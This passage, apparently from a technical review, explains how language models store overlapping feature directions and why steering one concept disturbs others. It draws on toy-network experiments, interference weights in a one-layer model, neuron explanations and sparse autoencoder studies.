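The larger n is, the longer the push must be. Ten random readouts take up only 1% of the dimensions, and protecting them raises the push needed by about 0.5%. Protecting 500 removes half of the squared length of the French direction. A push of length 1 along the remainder then moves French by only 0.71, so we need a push of length 1.41 to move it by 1. This longer push raises the typical side effect on unprotected features from 0.032 to 0.045. The total of the squared side effects rises from about 10 to 19, even though the 500 protected features contribute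 nothing.

In general, the push needed is 1/√(1 − n/m). With 900 protected readouts it is 3.2, and the squared side effects total about 91. With 1,000 independent readouts, no push is possible, because only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. We therefore cannot protect all 10,000 features, but we can protect a short list with only a slightly larger push.

Protecting a readout may not protect the behaviour we associate with it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested pairs of behaviours in which steering towards one also produced the other. After the second behaviour's direction was removed from the steering vector at every layer, the vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it could also still produce the other one. Overlap between the two measured directions therefore doesn't fully explain the side effect. The model may also read the second behaviour along unmeasured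 directions, or later layers may reintroduce it.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) instead describes the activations by one coordinate for each chosen concept, plus a remainder, and changes one coordinate at a time. The other chosen coordinates stay fixed by construction. Algebraically, though, changing one coordinate still adds a multiple of that concept's original direction to the activations, so any later part of the model that takes an inner product with an overlapping direction is subject to the same side effect as before. The side effects disappear only if the model itself extracts the concepts from the activations in the same way as the new coordinates.

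### Linear readouts and sparse decoding

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show why it matters how a model reads its features. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which overlap by 0.71. The readout vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1.41) for happy still recover both values exactly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Adding the cat direction to the activation raises the cat readout by 1 and leaves the happy readout unchanged. Adding cat's readout vector instead raises the cat readout by 2 and lowers the happy readout by 1.41.

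The overlap between two feature directions can therefore overstate how much pushing one concept affects the other, and an accurate probe can make a poor steering vector. Garg and colleagues construct cases with many features in which almost all the directions point the same way, yet linear readouts still work, but these cases require long vectors. If all the directions and readout vectors have lengths near 1, each readout vector must nearly match its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be almost at right angles.

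Their main result is that a layer width proportional to k² log d is enough for linear readouts to recover the values of all d features to within a fixed error ε, when at most k features are present at once and each value is between −1 and 1. Random directions in that many dimensions overlap by less than ε/k, so k of them together contribute an error of less than ε.

No arrangement can do much better, because the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(d/k). In a narrower layer, at least one readout vector overlaps by more than ε/k with 2k or more other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text with k of those features would push the readout beyond the permitted error. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't lower this requirement when the task is to tell whether a feature is present, because an increasing function can't correct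 a readout that is higher for a text without the feature than for one with it.

Sparse decoding searches for the feature values that reproduce the activations exactly and have the smallest total absolute value. It needs a width proportional to only k log(d/k), where k is the number of features present and d is the total number of features. Doubling k roughly doubles the width needed for sparse decoding but roughly quadruples it for linear readouts.

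Adding αw₁ to the activations changes the value of exactly one feature. A sparse decoder would recover the new values correctly at any steering strength, provided the layer is wide enough for the number of features present. The same push can therefore cause many side effects or none, depending on how later layers read the activations. Each neuron in the next feed-forward layer starts from a linear readout, so the nearly quadratic requirement applies to what a single neuron can detect. Several layers together could in principle come closer to sparse decoding.

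These width requirements also cover the worst possible combination of features, which may be rare in ordinary text. The most similar pair among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.18. If we count a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5, knowing that no overlap exceeds 0.18 guarantees correct answers only when at most two features are active. But crosstalk usually cancels, so with 20 randomly chosen features active at strength 1, only about 2 of the 10,000 answers would be wrong.

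### Related and important features

The features in the example are all unrelated, but many concepts tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Some of these networks used 1,000 dimensions, as in the example. The networks arranged related words so that the crosstalk between them helped. For example, "December" contributed to the readout for "Christmas".

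The paper analyses an ideal case in which the word patterns vary in only m independent ways and a linear network can reconstruct them perfectly. The squared length of a word's direction is then m/d on average, or 0.1 with the example's numbers. This means the word supplies only a tenth of its own readout, and the words it occurs with supply the rest. If we apply the push formula to a word whose direction has this average squared length, the squared side effects still total 9 times the squared effect on the target. But they now fall mainly on related words, so steering towards December would also steer towards Christmas.

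*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports comparable relationships in real models. The researchers used pairs of antonyms to find directions in a model's token embeddings for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the 0.03 typical of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These similarities closely followed the correlations between the same scales in people's ratings of words.

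They then moved the embeddings of 301 words along each direction and asked the models which of two antonyms fitted each word better. The effects on the other scales were roughly proportional to cosine similarity, as the push formula predicts. Moving "winter" towards beautiful, for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. For the most similar pairs, the side effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest of the three main models (one billion parameters). With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect would pass the example's threshold at a strength of only 0.67, so closely related concepts may leave little or no usable range. Kozlowski and colleagues also transformed the embeddings to reduce correlations between directions, but this lowered the match with human ratings by about 20%.

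Training may also divide the overlap unequally. For directions of length 1, Shi and colleagues define a feature's capacity as 1 divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all the directions, including itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. In the example, 500 features could each have their own dimension, and we could steer them without affecting any other readout. The other 9,500 would share the remaining 500 dimensions, and each one's squared overlaps with the others would total at least 18 on average, instead of 9.

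In one toy model that Shi and colleagues review, the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions. Importance here means the effect on the training loss, so a concept that matters to a user might still share dimensions with other concepts.

### Uncertain directions and later layers

The calculations also assume that we know the concept's direction. In practice, researchers usually estimate it from examples, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other features common in those examples can contaminate the estimate. A poor choice of examples can do more harm than superposition. Suppose legal text is present in 50% of our French examples and 20% of the others, always at strength 1. The difference between the two averages then includes 0.3 times the legal direction. Steering with this difference moves the legal readout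 by about 0.3 for every 1 that it moves the French readout, which is about ten times the typical crosstalk.

The push formula describes the layer where we add the vector, and the residual stream then carries that vector forward. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, while keeping the changes made by the layers in between. In all 14 cases, across two models, this removed the intended effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The effect therefore depended on the added vector itself through much of the network, so the formula is also relevant to the later layers that read the vector.

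However, those layers can respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes directions in which a small change to the steering vector drastically alters behaviour. An overlap of 0.03 with such a direction could affect behaviour more than a much larger overlap with other directions.

Later layers may also suppress small disturbances, much as the threshold does in the example. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activations of six language models towards chosen directions at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect. The models were also more sensitive to directions for concepts such as gender or a particular language than to mixtures of two such directions. Random directions showed no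 such difference.

We would expect this if the models preserve genuine features while filtering out crosstalk. But the difference is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, the typical fitted curve implies that an even mixture has to be pushed only about 5% further to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their imperfect estimates of the directions made the difference look smaller than it is. They also note that the resistance to small rotations could reflect a general robustness unrelated to correcting crosstalk.

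Some correction happens in the text the model generates. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models steered off topic sometimes correct themselves and return to the question while the steering is still active. This reduces the effect of steering but doesn't remove it.

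## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

The calculations so far assumed that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. But training could instead produce a network that stores a few features without interference and ignores the rest. Researchers can find out which happens by training small networks on artificial inputs, because they can read every feature's direction from the weights.

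### Compressing and recovering features

Elhage and colleagues carried out the founding experiment in their toy-model work of 2022. Their network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter vector h = Wx, and tries to recover the list from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i and also its readout vector. Each value in x is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

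L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + …

where I_i is an importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

One series of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. These first formed pairs with opposite directions, then more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased further. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

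A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always present, placed the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each occurred in only 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. For an input with a single feature, the ReLU turns the two negative readouts into zeros. The network reduced the neighbours' positive readouts with a small negative bias, and lengthened the directions slightly to restore the active feature's readout. If one feature occurred more often than the others, the pentagon stretched to leave more space around that feature's direction. If one was much rarer, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

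Rare features can share dimensions with little error because they seldom occur together. With the earlier directions for French text, dogs and legal text, 120 degrees apart, the readouts are wrong only when two or three of the properties are present. Suppose each property is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. If two are present, each of their readouts is 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. If all three are present, each readout is 0, for an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing French and dogs at right angles and always guessing p for legal text gives an average error of p(1 − p). If p is 0.05, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one third.

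As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained networks without the ReLU and found no superposition. A network with m dimensions learned only the m most important features, however sparse the features were. In the triangle, without a ReLU, one feature at strength 1 causes an error of −0.5 in each of the other two readouts. With the best bias, the average error is 1.5p(1 − p), compared with p(1 − p) for dropping a feature. Both errors fall by the same factor as features become rarer, so rarity never makes sharing dimensions worthwhile. Shorter directions reduce the triangle's error, but only to the level of dropping a feature.

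Shi and colleagues study an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. If both features are rare, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variance, while a linear readout never recovers more than half. So a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature.

Small networks switch abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it in a shared dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature and training ten networks for each combination. The second feature was absent, shared the dimension or had it to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, and the Redwood researchers found that the boundaries look quite different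 with other activation functions. It is therefore well established that such networks use superposition, but the sparsity at which it begins depends on the network's design.

### Features that occur together

Independent features are a poor model of language, where some properties tend to occur together and others exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that came in bundles, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. The networks tended to store the features of one bundle at right angles to each other. With too little room for that, they placed the features close together, and with even less room, they merged two features into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension and point in opposite directions.

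In a larger network with two bundles, the features within each bundle barely overlapped, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If large models arranged their features like this, steering would mostly disturb features that are absent from the passage, and a threshold can filter out small disturbances of that kind. But this arrangement needs enough room to keep each bundle's features apart. In the tightly compressed networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words overlapped, so steering would mainly disturb features that are likely to be present.

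Overlap also makes these networks easier to disturb through their inputs. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging change to an input, limited to 10% of the average input's length. The networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Shi and colleagues describe a more direct test by Stevinson and colleagues, who widened a small classifier until it had one dimension for every class. The learned directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that overlap caused the vulnerability in these networks. These attacks are worst cases, so a steering vector not designed to do harm should have milder side effects.

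### Sharing neurons to compute

The compressed layer in these networks has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, the features began to line up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, many neurons each responded to only one feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons were polysemantic.

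Another network was trained to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing each feature separately takes two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features that way. When inputs were sparse, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so nearly all of their strongest activations came from the same feature. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations, as Geva and colleagues did, would conclude that such a neuron represented only that feature.

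Some neurons mainly corrected the crosstalk of others. In one pattern, a neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½ and passes its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output in exactly this case, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. Silencing the inhibiting neuron would let through a false signal four times as large as the correct one.

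Whether a network learns to share neurons among features also depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about networks that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues found that such a network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task had accidentally included a small linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it.

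Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixture. When trained on squared error, their network handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily, it handled all of them. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. They then moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Someone who knew which neurons each feature used could therefore make targeted changes despite the sharing.

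### Sharing without a shortage of dimensions

Features can also share a neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, calls this incidental polysemanticity and attributes it to random initialisation. The researchers used a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features and an added penalty that favours sparse activations. Before training, each feature is by chance slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the rest. The penalty strengthens this largest weight and shrinks the others until only that neuron represents the feature.

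The probability that two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the stronger one displaces the weaker. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU zeroes out the interference and both features stay on the neuron. With d features there are about d²/2 pairs, and about half have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about d²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments across this range matched the formula. Noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

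These pairs overlap completely, unlike the features of a rotated network. Their directions have an inner product of −1, so a change that raises one feature lowers the other by the same amount. A wider layer makes such accidents less common but does not rule them out. However, each training input contained exactly one feature, so the overlap never hurt the network's performance. Training on inputs that contain both features would favor separating them, but the experiment does not show how many pairs would still overlap. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from accidents, rotations or a shortage of dimensions.

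### Unwanted connections between features

When features share dimensions, the connections between them do too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) returns to the compress-and-recover network and examines the product WᵀW. Each entry in this matrix is a virtual weight, the total effect of one feature on the output of another through the compressed layer. The network only has to pass each feature on to its own output, so with 100 features, 100 of the virtual weights are useful. The other 9,900 are interference weights, which exist because the features' directions overlap.

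The three researchers compressed the 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature present in 2% of inputs, and trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly and the interference weights had more structure, but the interference weights still differed between the networks. So for unrelated features, a side effect in one model may be absent from another with the same training data. Related features are different because the data influence which of their directions overlap.

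In this network the useful weights are easy to recognise because they are the largest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and each output depending on several inputs. Useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate the two. The researchers had seen something similar in a language model and searched for settings that produced this overlap, so the experiment shows that it can occur, but not how often. They describe their results as preliminary.

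They also point out that two features can share a useful weight. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, so changing it to 3 to strengthen one feature would strengthen the other equally.

### A one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct connection from a current token to a possible next token is the inner product of the first token's embedding and the second token's unembedding vector. The embedding and unembedding matrices contain about 2.1 million numbers but determine 16.8 million connections, so training cannot set each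 connection separately.

To describe the feed-forward layer in the same way, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's output using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, including those that pass through the four attention heads. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

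The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Each part of the model also favours a wrong token on its own. The direct path as a whole, which also includes the token's position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three score it fairly highly and their sum favours it. Amplifying any one of them enough would produce a wrong token.

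Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. For a weight w that leads to an output token, it is

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the model's probability for the token at the end. A large weight towards an implausible token therefore has little effect. For example, with s = 1, a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 is about 500 times as effective as a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN", because other parts of the model lowered the score of "utions".

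Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove a weight. The token "utions" never follows "IN", so a positive weight from "IN" to "utions" is always harmful, because it can only take probability away from the right answer. Ranking the connections from "IN" by helpfulness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list. The top two became "T" and "E", both plausible continuations of a word in capitals.

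Across the model, weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. Another feature responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. These weights were harmful, though they had little effect on ordinary text.

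Turner and colleagues did not steer the model, but we can work out what amplifying this French feature would do. The model has no later layers and no normalisation, so adding α to the feature's activation adds α times each of its weights to the corresponding token score. In a French passage, a small α would mainly shift probability among the likely French continuations. But the tokens with the largest weights are in Arabic script, and as the steering strength α grows, they must eventually overtake all the others.

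Large weights can also cancel each other out. The strongest positive inputs to a feature for line breaks in computer code came from the token's position in the text, but the feature didn't track position, because the direct input from position and the input through attention added up to a nearly constant value. Negative weights from other kinds of white space cancelled the signal from attention at those tokens, which made the feature specific to line breaks. Editing only the direct position weights would upset the balance and change when the feature is active.

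### How common interference is, and what it costs

To estimate how common harmful weights are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled virtual weights over a billion tokens. About 48% helped on average, 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, although many of the harmful weights had values too close to zero to be sure of the sign. Their total harm was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful weights. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same type.

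We would expect this from training, which corrects a harmful connection only to the extent that the connection raises the loss on training text. This also means that the harm is small only on ordinary text. Steering can produce activations that ordinary text rarely or never produces, and training has not pushed the model to suppress its unwanted connections on those activations.

The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, or about a 1% drop in the probability of the right token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing them in order of size instead did far worse. Turner and colleagues had hoped to find a small set of meaningful connections, but about 100 million weights remain after the 70% cut. When they kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance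 suffered badly. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for this, and that another description of the same model might need far fewer weights.

Pruning also doesn't repair the model itself. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so we can't remove it by deleting a single parameter from the original model. To weaken the connection from "IN" to "utions", we would have to change the embedding of "IN" or the unembedding vector of "utions". The first change would also affect the scores of other tokens after "IN", and the second would affect the score of "utions" after other tokens. Other researchers instead train models from the start to have mostly zero weights.

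### From small networks to large ones

In the toy networks the researchers chose the features, so the overlap they found cannot result from badly estimated directions. Training produces the overlap in networks with a ReLU but not in networks without one. The one-layer model extends this result to real text. Some of its transcoder features are polysemantic, and its attention heads probably are too, so part of the apparent interference may come from a poor description of the model. The direct connections between tokens avoid this problem because the vocabulary is known exactly, so the connection from "IN" to "utions" is the strongest single piece of evidence that a shortage of dimensions creates associations absent from the training data.

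We can't infer from these experiments how much overlap a large model has. That depends on the number of features, how rare they are, which of them occur together and how much each one matters to the loss, all of which are unknown for a large model. A wider residual stream reduces the typical overlap of two random directions, but a larger model probably has more features to store. It also has normalisation and many more layers, which may suppress or amplify crosstalk. In addition, the one-layer model's training ended while its loss was still falling.

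Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but they were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would. They also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more neurons because they run only some of them at a time. That argument applies to neurons, but information still has to pass between experts through a residual stream of fixed width.

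A larger model may also have interference weights. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, which found many virtual weights connecting features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Overlapping directions would produce such connections. But no one measured how these weights affect the loss, and some may be useful in rare texts that the sample did not include.

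## Observations of neurons and features in large language models

Nobody chose the features of a large language model, so researchers have to infer them from its activations. The simplest approach is to examine one neuron at a time. In an example from the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a neuron for the concept "blue" would have a high activation when the text mentions blue and an activation near zero otherwise, and changing that activation would make blue-related output more or less likely. The review adds that individual neurons are often polysemantic instead.

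### Explaining one neuron at a time

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) was an early large-scale attempt to explain individual neurons, and it covered all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 neurons (0.6%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A neuron with a low score isn't necessarily polysemantic. It may represent one thing that people have no word for, or GPT-4 may have explained it badly, since its explanations were worse than those written by humans.

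The high scores are not reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these 1,700 neurons on new sentences. Only 64% of the examples that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. A neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. The original score missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five of them chosen for their strong activations. Huang and colleagues also copied a neuron's activation from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their explanations.

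They then trained linear probes to detect each concept from several neurons. Probes using the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched the concept reached an F1 score (which accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of 0.73, while probes using 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69. The small gap is good evidence that information about these concepts is spread widely across neurons, though a probe can't show which of those neurons the model uses.

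### Patterns in random directions

People can find patterns in coordinates that have no special meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early transformer. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers, or coordinates, taken from the final layer at a special marker token. They then collected the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest values for a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, cards or a walkie-talkie.

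Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained top sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of the 29 random sets.

The comparison with random sentences shows that the patterns were mostly real. But the comparison with random directions shows that any direction would probably have produced a pattern, so finding one is no evidence that a coordinate is special. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the same coordinate yielded an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across them. To show that a coordinate represents a concept, researchers would have to find the same pattern in several datasets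 and do better than random directions.

### Neurons in feed-forward layers

Neurons inside feed-forward layers have an activation function, unlike the coordinates in the BERT study, and this makes a large difference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are" rather than "the parents is". They replaced the activations of all other units with averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right form. Sets of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of the coordinates that the same layers write to the residual stream. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve almost the whole preference, and replacing only those 200 with averages removed it.

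Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so this grammatical distinction is spread over more than one neuron but not all of them. However, the sentences followed simple templates, and the same neurons may have other functions in other texts.

How mixed a neuron looks depends on which activations we examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the strongest activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features. Across the whole range of activations, the neurons were clearly more mixed than the features and resembled the neurons in the small network that computed absolute values. Setting such a neuron to zero would remove its weaker meanings along with the main one. Neurons also failed to isolate narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly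 to the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

Some of the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons comes from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to ambiguous words. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form, so the neuron may have responded only to the word. But some neurons do mix concepts. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) predicted neurons' activations better when they allowed each neuron several separate meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

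Bricken and colleagues also explain why ordinary training can produce such neurons without superposition. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, each feature predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. When the researchers trained models that allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

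### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find directions nobody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained on a model's activations. Its entries are called latents, and their number, which the researcher chooses, is usually several times the number of coordinates. For an activation vector h, it first computes how active each latent is:

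f = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + c)

Each row of W_e is a readout vector, and b and c are learned offsets. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents' directions d₁, d₂, and so on, each of length 1:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …. The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same vector in many ways. The earlier directions for French text, dogs and legal text add up to zero, so a passage with only a dog could be written as 1 × dog, or as 2 × dog + 1 × French + 1 × legal. The coefficients sum to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty. An encoder that reads along the three directions produces the first description immediately, because the ReLU sets the negative readouts for French and legal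 text to zero.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each latent most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common, so they need the same controls as when they interpret neurons.

Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger decoding methods because they worried that these might find features the model itself cannot use, so they chose an encoder about as powerful as one of the model's own feed-forward layers. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, although no single neuron did. They argued that a typical latent was much easier to interpret than a typical neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with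 dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents. They found latents for very specific concepts, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. The study that used 4,096 latents also trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. About 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were never active in a large sample of text. Yet that dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. The method supports the claim that many recognisable concepts have directions not aligned with neurons, but it can't determine how many features share each dimension.

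### Why a latent is not yet a concept

Being able to interpret a latent is weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

Another check is to train a dictionary twice from different random starting values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders of about 32,000 latents, only about 9,800 latents had a close match in the other run, and most of these closely matched a single neuron of the original model. About 94% of the latents that matched a neuron recurred, compared with about 9% of the rest. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred. Neurons thus seem to be a better unit of analysis than their reputation suggests, at least in late layers, where latents that match a neuron account for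 58 to 83% of all latent activity in Gemma 3 models. Many of the other latents are easy to interpret, but another run would divide the same activity differently.

The size of the dictionary also affects what a latent means. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded mainly to letters, digits, and encoded English text, respectively. This is called feature splitting. Someone who wanted to suppress base64 would have to find all three, and the method doesn't determine which level of detail matches the concept.

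Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", had absorbed part of the direction for S, so the first was not needed for that word.

The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to fold "starts with S" into the latent for "short". Suppose the two features have directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents would incur a penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the directions would reproduce the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, using the single latent loses no accuracy. But setting the S latent to zero would then leave the S information in "short" untouched, and strengthening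 the "short" latent would also strengthen S. The model may still represent the letter consistently, in which case the failure comes from the dictionary rather than from superposition in the model.

A latent can also combine several concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the latent directions of another. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Strengthening this latent would strengthen all of these directions. Whether that is a side effect depends on whether our concept of Einstein includes being a scientist.

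Even a consistent latent may respond to words more than to their meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18 to 32% of the active latents in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, and a dictionary four times as large did no better.

### Concepts with more than one direction

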